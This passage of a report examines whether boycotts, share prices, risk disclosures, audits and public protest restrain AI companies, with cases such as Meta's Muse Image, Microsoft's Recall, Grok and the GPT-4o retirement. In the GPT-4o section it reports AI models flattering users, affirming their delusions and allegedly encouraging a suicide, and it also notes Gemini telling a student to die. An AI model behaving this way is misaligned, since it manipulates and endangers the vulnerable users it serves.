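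At Princeton University, Graves, Peng and colleagues built a browser extension that showed ChatGPT users how much energy and water their questions consumed, in units such as cups of water and hours of light bulb use (*GPTFootprint*, 2025). A score fell with heavy use, and after every seven questions a message suggested a break. Nine students used the extension for a week. On average they said they had learned a lot, and several felt guilty. Their concern about the effects of their ChatGPT use rose from 3.0 to 3.55 on a five-point scale.

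The students asked 18.6% more questions in total. Four asked fewer, four asked more and one asked the same number. The student whose use rose most, by 1,500%, had writing to do. One who cut back wrote that the information was "Not upsetting enough to swear off ChatGPT altogether." Some thought their own share was too small to matter, and one wanted the companies to take responsibility instead.

The trial had only nine participants and no comparison group, so the results don't establish that the extension failed. Graves and colleagues attribute the overall rise to the small sample and short trial. The students' explanations are more useful than the total. They accepted the information and felt bad about it, but they had essays and job applications to finish. Switching to another chatbot wouldn't have helped, since it would also have used energy and water. Unlike people who object only to OpenAI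 and can switch to Claude, people who object to AI in general have to give it up entirely.

### What a lasting boycott needs

Rutger Bregman, a historian who promoted QuitGPT, argued that boycotts succeed when they are narrow and easy, with a clear target and good alternatives. Daniel Diermeier, a scholar of corporate reputation whom Hendel and colleagues cite, lists four conditions: customers care passionately, taking part requires little sacrifice, the issue is easy to understand, and the press covers it widely. The table compares the boycotts on three features that affect whether people join and whether the company can satisfy the boycotters.

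| Boycott | Easy substitute? | Can others see who takes part? | Specific demand? | Sales | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French wine, 2003 | Yes | Sometimes | None that winemakers could meet | Disputed | None possible |
| Cottage cheese, 2011 | Limited | Yes, on Facebook | A price below 5 shekels | Down for about six weeks | Price about a quarter lower for years |
| Goya, 2020 | For some products | Rarely | Unclear | Up for less than three weeks | Chief executive stood by his remarks |
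| Spotify, 2022 | Yes, but playlists are hard to move | Rarely | Act on misinformation in one podcast | No effect on paying subscribers | Added advice notices and kept the podcast |
| Bud Light, 2023 | Yes | Yes, in bars | Unclear | Down by more than a quarter for months | Put managers on leave |
| ChatGPT, 2026 | Yes | Only if people post about it | Several at once | Probably down by well under 2% | Reworded the contract and kept it |

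Customers seem more likely to stay away when they can easily switch to a substitute and other people can see their choice. Bud Light met both conditions and had the longest loss of the six cases. Drinkers could show their position each time they ordered in a bar. Someone who leaves ChatGPT can post a screenshot of the cancellation once, but after that nobody knows which chatbot they use at home. The six cases are all famous, and economists chose several of them because they were unusual, so they can suggest that these conditions matter but not prove it.

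A specific demand gives the company a way to end the dispute. Bud Light's critics never agreed on anything the brewer could do to win them back, so it had little to gain by giving way. The Israeli campaign demanded a specific price. Its boycott lasted only weeks, but the dairies kept their prices near that level for years, partly because shoppers and officials would notice at once if they raised them.

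QuitGPT's supporters wanted OpenAI to stop working with the Pentagon, protect Americans from surveillance and stay out of politics, but they disagreed about which mattered most. OpenAI could respond to the easiest demand with new wording and expect some of the anger to fade. A partial response would have been easier to recognise if the campaign had asked for one thing outsiders could check, such as removing a feature from the app or publishing the contract's full text on AI use. The campaign would also have had to stay in the news long enough for somebody to check.

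## Share prices, company filings and repeat tests after AI harms

A harm that drives away few customers can still cost a company money through fines, lawsuits and repairs. Investors who expect such costs will pay less for its shares, sometimes long before a court hears the case. Companies listed in the United States must also use their filings to tell investors about risks that could hurt the business financially. Share prices and filings can therefore help show which AI harms cost the company money and which fall only on the people harmed.

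### How an event study works

Barnett and King used an event study to measure how chemical accidents affected share prices. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, set out the method, which expert witnesses use in shareholder lawsuits:

1. Choose a period before the news and measure how the share normally moves when the market and its industry move.
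2. Take the actual market and industry returns on the day of the news, and work out from them how the share should have moved.
3. Subtract this predicted return from the actual one. The difference, called the abnormal return, is the estimated effect of the news.

Suppose a share normally falls 1.2% when the market falls 1%. On the day of a scandal the market falls 2% and the share falls 4%. The predicted fall is 2.4%, so the abnormal return is −1.6%, a loss of $800 million for a company worth $50 billion. But if the share's return often differs from the prediction by 1.5 percentage points on days without news, this one result could be chance. Researchers therefore average over many incidents, so that the random movements partly cancel out.

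The result combines all the losses investors expect from the news, so it mixes lost business with fines and legal bills. Johannesson and colleagues also warn that AI news can move the benchmark. If an accident at a leading AI company makes investors doubt the whole industry, the industry index falls too, and subtracting that fall hides part of the damage.

### Why Amazon's 8% fall misleads

In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". In *Designing for Ethical AI*, a doctoral thesis on hiring software, Narayanan (2025) notes that Amazon's share price fell 8% as the news spread, from $93.52 on 9 October to $85.97 on 11 October. Shareholders lost more than $70 billion of the company's value of about $900 billion.

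The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, also dropped about 5.3% over the same two days. Amazon's shares tended to swing more than the index. If they normally fell 1.5% for every 1% fall in the market, they should have fallen 7.9% without any news about Amazon, which leaves about 0.2 percentage points of the actual drop for the hiring tool to explain. If they normally moved one for one with the market, 2.8 points remain, or about $25 billion, which would be a surprisingly large loss over an internal tool that Amazon had already abandoned.

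Narayanan says the link is only potential, and makes similar comparisons for two other companies. Estée Lauder's shares fell 11% in March 2022 while the BBC promoted a documentary about three make-up artists who lost their jobs after an algorithm assessed their video interviews. The shares rose 4.6% on the day it aired, which Narayanan connects with the company's settlement with the women. But Estée Lauder sells heavily in China, where share prices had been collapsing that month and rallied sharply the same day after the government promised support. Apple's share price barely moved in November 2019 after customers complained that its credit card offered women less credit.

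### What event studies of AI incidents have found

Studies that account for market-wide price movements still find losses. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examines 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and finds that they reduced the companies' value. Inaccuracy did the most damage, followed by safety failures, privacy breaches and unfairness. Unfair treatment often falls on people the company has turned away, so this ranking fits the prediction that harm to people who are not customers costs a company little. Small companies suffered more than large ones.

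*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports much larger losses, averaging 21% in the short term after an AI incident. The figure comes from only five US companies, so one or two disasters could account for most of it. The companies also had higher bankruptcy risk and weaker cash flow than others, and some may already have been in trouble. The rest of the financial industry lost just 0.13% over three days. Investors seem to have blamed the company concerned, whereas chemical accidents in the years after Bhopal lowered share prices across the whole chemical industry.

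Research on other kinds of misconduct suggests that most scandals cost companies little. Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026) studied 44,859 news items about companies' environmental, social and governance failings and found losses of up to $89.78 million, about 0.2% of the value of a $50 billion company. Investors reacted more when the failing was severe, when it mattered to the company's finances and when an influential outlet reported it. *Are Firms Penalized for Their Involvement in Human Rights Violations* (Engelen, 2025) found no effect from accusations of human rights violations, regardless of press coverage or the involvement of campaign groups.

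### Do investors charge for AI risk in advance?

Share prices could also restrain companies before anything goes wrong. If investors demand a higher return from companies that handle AI carelessly, those companies' shares will be worth less and raising money will cost them more.

*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) looks for a share-price penalty after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It compares companies by their ESG scores, which rating agencies give for environmental, social and governance record, and leaves out technology firms to study users of AI rather than its makers. After adjusting for market movements, shares in the lowest-scoring fifth of companies fell 2.9% over the next two weeks, while shares in the highest-scoring fifth rose about 1%. The gap was larger among companies more exposed to AI and came mainly from the social part of the score,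 especially privacy and data security. Investors also paid more for options that insure against a crash in the low-scoring companies' shares, but analysts didn't change their profit forecasts.

The penalty did not last. Among companies highly exposed to AI, buying the low scorers and betting against the high scorers would have returned about 55% over 2023 and 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this return as investors' reward for bearing the risk of an AI disaster. It could also mean investors overreacted in December 2022 and then corrected themselves.

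A different test gives less evidence that investors demand higher returns for the risk of AI scandals. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 to track news about four kinds of AI risk: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and harm to the economy and environment. Shen then tested whether the shares most sensitive to each kind of news earned higher returns. Only misinformation had a reliable effect, of about half a percentage point a month. Misinformation coverage peaked mainly around AI policy developments, such as the passage of the EU AI Act, so Shen thinks investors were responding to how clear the rules were, which is closer to the threat of law than to fear of public anger.

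Shen's reasoning also explains why investors might ignore the risk of a scandal at a single company. Someone who owns shares in 500 companies loses little when one of them is disgraced, so they don't need a higher return for bearing that risk. A careless company may therefore find it no harder than a careful one to raise money until a scandal breaks, though its shares can still fall then.

### What companies tell investors about AI harms

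US securities law requires listed companies to disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy or sell. A company that misstates them can face legal liability. Harm to other people is material only if it could hurt the company financially, so the risk sections of these filings are a rough record of the AI harms that companies think could cost them money.

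Disclosing a risk in advance may also reduce what an incident costs a company. Tianqi Jiang and colleagues found in 2026 that share prices react less to AI incidents whose risks the company had already disclosed, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). Investors may have already accounted for the risk, or may expect the disclosure to help the company defend itself in court. If even a vague warning has this effect, companies can protect themselves without making their products safer.

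Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well the warnings in company filings match the harms. They collected 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026 from three public databases, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had supplied or used the AI systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the AI-related passages in the filings into 24 types of risk, and their labels agreed closely with those of human coders on a sample of 100 from each set. In 1,901 incidents, a company involved had suitable filings from both before and after the incident.

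In half of those cases (950), the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. In 845 cases it disclosed the risk both before and after, and in 99 it did so only after. In the other seven it dropped an earlier warning.

In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a type of harm already mentioned in filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%, but nothing in Alphabet's filings matched that harm.

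| Kind of harm | Examples | Incidents with no matching disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | False answers, unreliable products, security flaws | 33% |
| Harms to particular people or groups | Discrimination, loss of privacy, toxic content, lost jobs, unsafe reliance on AI | 55–64%, depending on the type |
| Harms to society at large | Disinformation, damage to the news, concentration of power | 98% |

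Company filings had disclosed the risk in advance for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society. Companies with many system failures might write fuller filings, so Allmendinger and colleagues compared the two kinds of harm within the 13 companies that had caused both. The share disclosed in advance still differed by 52 percentage points, compared with 61 across all incidents. Alphabet had disclosed the risk for 66% of its system failures and none of its harms to society. The figures were 61% and 4% for Meta, and 60% and none for Microsoft. Amazon and Apple had disclosed almost none of either.

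Even when companies disclose a system failure, they mostly describe it as a danger to themselves. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in the broad category of AI safety and failures, companies named only themselves as victims, through fines, lost revenue or damage to their reputation.

### Why disclosure has grown

The share of incidents without a matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The number without one stayed at roughly 25 to 35 a quarter, while the number with one grew from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70. Disclosure improved greatly for system failures and discrimination, but 96% of harms to society since 2024 have no matching disclosure, compared with 99% before.

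Companies did not seem to be learning from their own accidents. Among the companies that Allmendinger and colleagues followed, the share disclosing any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% by the third quarter of 2026. Only 6% of the new disclosures came within a year of a similar incident at the same company. Many companies began disclosing harms in early 2024, in the first annual reports after ChatGPT's first year on the market, so they were probably responding to general worry about AI.

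Incidents rarely changed what companies wrote in their filings. When a company had already disclosed the risk, it left the passage unchanged 45% of the time and made only general edits 44% of the time. The companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. In a separate 2026 study, Samir Chincholikar and Robin Chawla traced AI incidents into later filings and found that companies had specifically mentioned 1.3% of them.

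British annual reports are similar. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) examined 9,821 reports by 1,362 UK-listed companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports described both a specific mechanism and concrete controls. Seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed a harm that AI had caused. In 2025, 27.4% of reports warned of strategic or competitive risks from AI, and 15.9% warned of reputational or ethical ones. Companies seem to worry more about losing ground to rivals than about damage to their reputation.

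### How far to trust the filings data

The 98% figure depends on how finely the researchers divide the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the share of harms to society without a match falls to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then counts as a warning about damage to the news. If any mention of any AI harm counted, the share would be 33%, compared with 20% for system failures. But nearly half of the matches that Allmendinger and colleagues checked rested on a general sentence about the company's AI, so a stricter test would find less disclosure.

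The study covers only companies that file with the US regulator, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Among the excluded companies, TikTok, Anthropic and X have the next most incidents. Companies that depend most on one product's reputation may behave differently from Alphabet. The databases also rely on press reports, so they miss harms that no journalist noticed.

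The largest limitation is that Allmendinger and colleagues could observe what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost. An incident missing from the filings may have cost nothing, may have cost too little to matter to investors, or may have had a cost that the company left out. Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, so an incident that cost it $100 million would have used up about nine hours of profit. Only a very large penalty would oblige a company of that size to mention it.

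Disclosure can change conduct when it is specific. Since 2010, US law has required publicly listed mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports. Hans Christensen and colleagues found that injuries then fell at these owners' mines relative to mines whose owners did not have to report, even though the same records were already public elsewhere. Those reports had to include actual safety records for each mine, whereas most AI filings describe only possible harms.

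### Testing the same products twice

Outsiders can publish specific figures without waiting for a company to do so. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software that guesses a person's sex from a photo. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photos of 1,270 members of parliament, and found that all three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two vendors.

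| Vendor | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

Within months, all three named vendors had released new versions with far fewer errors. Amazon and Kairos still had error rates close to the named vendors' original rates. This is some of the best evidence that publicity can change an AI product, because the auditors measured the change themselves.

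The comparison isn't a true experiment. The first test didn't include Amazon and Kairos, so they may also have improved, from a worse start. The named vendors knew which test they had to pass and may have improved more on those photographs than on ordinary ones. They also had a commercial reason to make the repair, since a more accurate product is easier to sell. A vendor would have less reason to fix a fault that customers didn't mind.

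In December 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory, published test results for 189 face-recognition algorithms and named their developers. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched photographs of African American and Asian people 10 to 100 times more often than photographs of white people. The laboratory still tests products that developers submit, so buyers can see whether a vendor has improved.

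The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, scores AI developers on how much they reveal about their models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers invited companies to supply information, and fell to 40 in 2025. New questions and new companies explain some of the fall, but repeated public scoring did not produce steady improvement.

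Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and post a summary online. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found 18 audit reports. The law lets employers judge whether it covers their tools, so outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a breach. None of these later efforts compared vendors named in an audit with similar vendors that were not, so they can't show how much the naming itself achieved.

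### Traceable and diffuse harms

Reputational pressure can discourage a harm when the victim knows about it, can tell which company caused it and can make that company pay. A car crash usually meets all three conditions because it happens at a known time, to known people, in a car with the maker's name on it, and the injured can sue. Tesla had warned investors of the relevant type of risk before 93% of its recorded incidents, the highest share among the companies that disclosed most. Visible errors are also hard to ignore. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) reports that the technology site CNET corrected more than half of its machine-written articles after outsiders found mistakes in them.

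Harms to society do not meet these conditions. If false stories generated by AI make people trust all news a little less, nobody can say which story caused this or whose model wrote it. The damage also has no date, so an event study cannot measure it, and an incident database will record only the episodes that reached the press. The evidence on share prices is therefore strongest for the harms that companies already have most reason to avoid.

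Hidden harms may have identifiable victims who don't know they were harmed. An online tutoring company, iTutorGroup, used software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. More than 200 applicants saw only their own rejection. According to Narayanan, the practice came to light when one of them applied twice with different dates of birth and got an interview only with the more recent one. The company agreed to pay $365,000, about $1,800 per applicant, because a government agency had sued, not because of investors or customers.

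Knowing who caused the harm may not be enough either. The Turkish news outlets knew that Google's search results had reduced their traffic, but they had no comparable search engine to move to, and readers don't notice when articles are missing from their results. Fraud victims know what they lost, yet companies had no matching disclosure for 42% of the incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation, many of them deepfake advertisements on platforms such as Facebook. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this partly to US law, which largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

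They suggest that public authorities could turn such harms into financial risks. The European Commission can fine the largest online platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual revenue, which for Alphabet would have been about $21 billion in 2024. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine online services up to 10%. Fines of that size would matter to investors, but a regulator has to show that a particular company broke a particular rule, which is hardest when many companies cause a harm together.

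## Cases where public anger met an AI product

Fines and lawsuits take months or years, yet companies have sometimes withdrawn an AI product within days of launching it. Others have kept their products available despite louder protests. The cases below can be compared by who objected, how quickly the company responded, what it lost by giving in, whether a regulator or lawsuit was involved, and whether the product came back.

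### Meta's Instagram feature

On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator, in its Meta AI app. One feature let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and get AI-made pictures of that person. Meta turned it on by default and didn't tell people when somebody used their face, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Opting out would not remove pictures already made, according to *Meta AI Image Generation Feature Is an Egregious Invasion of User Privacy*, a statement from the American consumer group Public Citizen.

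The talent agency CAA demanded clear, documented consent before anyone used a person's likeness. On 9 July SAG-AFTRA, the main American actors' union, urged all Instagram users to opt out. It called the default "an utter miscalculation of public sentiment", as The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026) reported. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, told Axios that the company was thinking about what to do next. Meta removed the feature on the afternoon of 10 July, about 77 hours after the launch.

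In *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), Meta originally promised that tagging a username would produce "a visual that's ready to post". It later deleted that passage, which Tubefilter (2026) had already quoted, and added a note conceding that the feature had "missed the mark".

Meta lost little by giving way. Muse Image kept working in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app, and its Instagram filters stayed too, according to Quartz (2026). Meta's plans to offer the generator to advertisers didn't change. The feature was also losing value during the dispute, because the union of the celebrities users would most want in their pictures was telling its members to opt out. An opt-in version would have met CAA's demand, but Meta would have had to build a consent system that few people might join.

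Meta also had legal reasons for caution. The Next Web noted that state attorneys general were seeking up to $1.4 trillion from the company over young people's safety, in a trial due the following month. Another dispute about people's pictures would have come at a bad time. But three days is very little time for a regulator to force a withdrawal, so public objections were probably the main cause.

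### Microsoft's Recall

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for a new line of Windows laptops. It would save a picture of the screen every few seconds so the owner could later search for anything they had seen. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default.

Security researchers did most of the damage to the reputation of Microsoft's Recall. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, showed that malware could read and copy its database of everything the user had viewed, and another researcher published a free tool that did so. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asked Microsoft what safeguards it had. On 7 June, 18 days after announcing Recall, Microsoft made it opt-in and promised stronger encryption. A week later it dropped Recall from the laptops' launch, which went ahead on time.

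Recall reached the public in April 2025, about ten months late. It was off by default, it required a fingerprint, face scan or PIN to open, and owners could remove it. Outsiders could check most of these changes. Because the product had a security flaw, this case can't show what anger would have achieved against a product that worked as intended.

The new version mainly protected the laptop's owner. Someone who sends a private message to a Recall user hasn't agreed to have it saved and can't tell when it has been. In May 2025 the messaging service Signal began blocking Recall from capturing its Windows app, and complained that Microsoft had given app makers no proper way to opt out. This fits the earlier prediction that companies do more about harm to customers than to other people.

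### Which limits on Grok followed which pressure

In December 2025 xAI gave its chatbot, Grok, new image-editing abilities on X, the social network that Elon Musk also owns. A user could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that users previously had to find a special tool, upload a photo, and publish the result somewhere else. The research group AI Forensics studied Grok images posted between 25 December and 1 January and found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", 81% of whom presented as women, according to Computer Weekly.

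Victims, journalists and governments objected at almost the same time, so the order of events matters.

| January 2026 | Pressure | What X did |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacts X and sets a deadline of the 9th | No new limit |
| 9th | Ofcom's deadline | Limits the public Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers |
| 10th–11th | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | No new limit |
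| 12th | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | No new limit |
| 14th | California's attorney general opens an investigation, and the British prime minister tells Parliament that X is acting to comply with the law | Announces two further limits |

On the day of Ofcom's deadline, X introduced the subscriber limit described in RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. The limit did little to satisfy the law, since an illegal image is still illegal when a paying user requests it. It reduced the number of people who could make the images and gave X a reason to sell subscriptions. Critics called it "monetizing abuse", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. X may have been responding to the regulator, the publicity or both.

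The first of the two limits of 14 January stopped the public Grok account from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing, and it applied worldwide, according to The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use*. The second stopped Grok from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only where such images are illegal. Crowell & Moring, however, understood both limits to apply only in those places.

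People were angry in many countries, but X blocked these images only where they were illegal, which is strong evidence that it was responding to legal pressure. When Ofcom (2026) opened its investigation, it noted that British law doesn't require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see, so X could comply in Britain and leave the feature on elsewhere. The worldwide limit looks more like a response to public anger, because it covered the account whose images everyone could see but reportedly not the Grok assistant that people use privately within X (Taylor Wessing, 2026). On the morning of 15 January, users in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear.

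The abuse continued after the press moved to other stories. Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and examined some 50,000 in which Grok made an image. About 3%, or roughly 1,500, produced a sexualised image of a real person without consent, and such images appeared throughout the period. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals. The 3% isn't directly comparable with AI Forensics' 53% from December, which counted anyone in minimal clothing, including people who may not have been real or may have consented.

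Legal pressure on X has worked slowly as well. Ofcom was still investigating in October, when it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert. An earlier audit, cited by Fontana and colleagues, gives a clearer comparison of how X responds under different rules. Researchers reported sexual images to X as non-consensual, and X removed none of them in three weeks, but it quickly removed such images when they were reported as copyright breaches. American copyright law gives platforms strong reasons to act on complaints, and at the time no comparable federal law covered non-consensual images.

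### Coca-Cola's Christmas advertisements

In November 2024 Coca-Cola released AI-generated remakes of its 1995 Christmas advertisement. Animators and other artists accused a rich company of replacing people like them, and many viewers found the human figures unsettling. A year later Coca-Cola released another AI-generated version, with mostly animals in place of people. The company's marketing chief told the *Wall Street Journal* that production had taken about a month, compared with a year for such campaigns in the past.

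The critics had little power over Coca-Cola. Most were filmmakers or admirers of film, and if any stopped buying its drinks, too few did for anyone to notice. The research firm System1, which tests advertisements on ordinary viewers, gave the 2024 version close to its maximum score. If Coca-Cola had given in, it would have lost a faster way of making later campaigns.

McDonald's in the Netherlands took down an AI-generated Christmas commercial in December 2025 after a few days of mockery. The company gave up only one short film in one country, near the end of the season. Viewers had also disliked the film's gloomy joke that Christmas is the worst time of the year, so AI wasn't the only cause of the mockery.

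### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

OpenAI made its fastest concession to ChatGPT's customers when they wanted an older model back. On Thursday 7 August 2025, it released GPT-5 and, without warning, removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. By Sunday Sam Altman had promised to restore it, and he called the sudden removal a mistake, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

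In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts that used the hashtag #Keep4o in the nine days from 6 August. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described an attachment to it, often as a friend or a source of comfort. Users who wrote about losing their choice of model were nearly twice as likely as others to demand rights or a say in the decision (27.7% against 14.9%). The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show the views of the most committed users rather than of users in general.

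Few of these users talked of moving to another chatbot. Lai explains that many saw their companion as inseparable from this one model, so no competitor could supply it. OpenAI (2026) later said that complaints from some of its Plus and Pro subscribers had persuaded it. These subscribers could cancel, which gave them more power over the company than customers without an alternative usually have. It was also easy for OpenAI to give in, because the model already existed and the company could keep charging the same people for using it.

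The warmth that users missed was also a safety problem. OpenAI had reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In the week of the protest, the *Wall Street Journal* reported dozens of published conversations in which ChatGPT had made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide while running GPT-4o. Customers' anger led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, even though the company said GPT-5 was better at avoiding "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" (Wu 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

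However, OpenAI made the August removal to replace a confusing menu of models with one system, and hadn't presented it as a safety decision. The conflict became more direct in September, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service might switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI meant this to protect people in distress, but many GPT-4o users saw it as taking the model away while still charging them for it.

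Wu, an independent researcher, collected 61,846 #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. In 42% of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to restore or keep GPT-4o. In 21%, they wanted it to stop or undo changes to how the model behaved, such as switching between models, safety mechanisms and other restrictions. The 21% also includes objections to ordinary changes to settings, so fewer than one in five may have been objecting to safety measures as such. An AI model sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked its reliability only on a different part of the coding, so these percentages are approximate.

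The people whom GPT-4o harmed were unlikely to organise against it. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced of a delusion has no reason to complain and may defend the chatbot. Their families can complain, but often only after the damage. Thousands of people who felt the model helped them could post every day. In terms of the earlier models, OpenAI faced a quick and visible loss of subscribers if it removed GPT-4o, and a slower, less certain loss through the courts if it didn't. Some OpenAI staff wanted GPT-4o gone. One, who posts as roon, called it "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon.

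On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Protest then rose past its August level to the highest in the eight months Wu studied, but this time OpenAI didn't give way. OpenAI's reasons were that newer models now offered more warmth and more choice of tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure makes the group still using GPT-4o look smaller than it was. If it refers to ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users, about 900,000 people were choosing the model every day. Only paying customers had been given GPT-4o back, so that was nearly 2% of the roughly 50 million people who could choose it. Even so, most of those who had needed it for work had probably moved on, and OpenAI gave two weeks' notice, which removed the complaint that had made it look careless in August.

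Seven more plaintiffs had also sued OpenAI in November 2025 over suicides and delusions that they blamed on GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't mention safety among its reasons for the retirement, but a company defending a model in court would avoid calling it dangerous. OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that software developers can still use GPT-4o through the API, which connects OpenAI's models to other companies' products. But Wu notes that OpenAI removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT from the API four days after the retirement.

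The protest did some good as well. OpenAI's first removal broke people's working routines overnight, and the sudden loss could also hurt users who had relied on the model through depression. For the February removal, OpenAI gave users two weeks' notice, a reason and newer models with adjustable personalities. The notice was still short by the standard of Platformer, which had argued that users deserve at least several months unless a model poses a catastrophic risk.

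### Staff rehired after AI did the work badly

Some retreats from AI please the public but are not caused by public anger. The research firm Forrester found that 55% of employers regretted laying off staff because of AI (Stan, 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*). Forrester expects companies to quietly reverse half of these layoffs and fill the jobs abroad or at much lower pay.

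Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example. In 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people again. Companies rehiring to repair their reputations would gain little by doing it quietly and offering returning workers worse terms.

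In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs because a voice bot was to take customers' calls. The finance workers' union said that call volumes were rising and took the bank to the national workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs. It had several reasons to back down, including the bot's failure, which gave the union its argument, and the tribunal's deadline for a response. European employers may soon face this sort of pressure more often, since Stan reports that a revised European directive will require them to consult staff, with financial penalties for companies that don't.

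### What the known cases leave out

Famous cases give a poor estimate of how often public anger works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies plan 100 AI features that would make people angry. Managers privately drop 40. The other 60 go ahead and draw protests, and companies withdraw 12 of them. Journalists cover all 12 withdrawals but only 8 of the 48 failed protests, because a company that carries on as before rarely makes the news.

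In this hypothetical example, protests succeeded in 12 of the 20 cases that made headlines (60%), but in only 12 of all 60 launched features (20%). Fear of backlash stopped 52 of 100 features once private decisions are included. Counting headlines therefore exaggerates the power of protests and misses most of the restraint. Nobody can correct for this gap because the real numbers are unknown.

Comparisons are less vulnerable to this problem when they look at how a company acted and not at how often companies give way.

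| Case | Main objectors | Time to first concession | Cost of giving way | Law or lawsuit in view? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Instagram feature, 2026 | Users, CAA, SAG-AFTRA, privacy groups | 3 days | One way of making pictures | Only in the background | Removed |
| Recall, 2024 | Security researchers | 18 days | About ten months' delay | Regulator's questions | Returned, off by default |
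| Grok images, 2025–26 | Victims, the public, governments | About two weeks | Part of a subscription's appeal | Yes, in several countries | Limited but never withdrawn |
| Coca-Cola advertisements, 2024 | Artists and some viewers | None | A faster way of making campaigns | No | Repeated in 2025 |
| Removal of GPT-4o, 2025 | Paying users | 3 days | Running one more model | Not over the removal | Restored for six months |
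| Retirement of GPT-4o, 2026 | Remaining users | None | Running a little-used model and more legal risk | Yes, over the model's effects | Stayed retired |

OpenAI's two decisions about GPT-4o are the most useful to compare, since the company, the product and the protesters were largely the same. The second protest was louder but failed. By then, GPT-4o's users were a smaller part of OpenAI's business, and keeping the model carried more legal risk. The business and legal consequences of giving in were a better guide to the result than the amount of anger.

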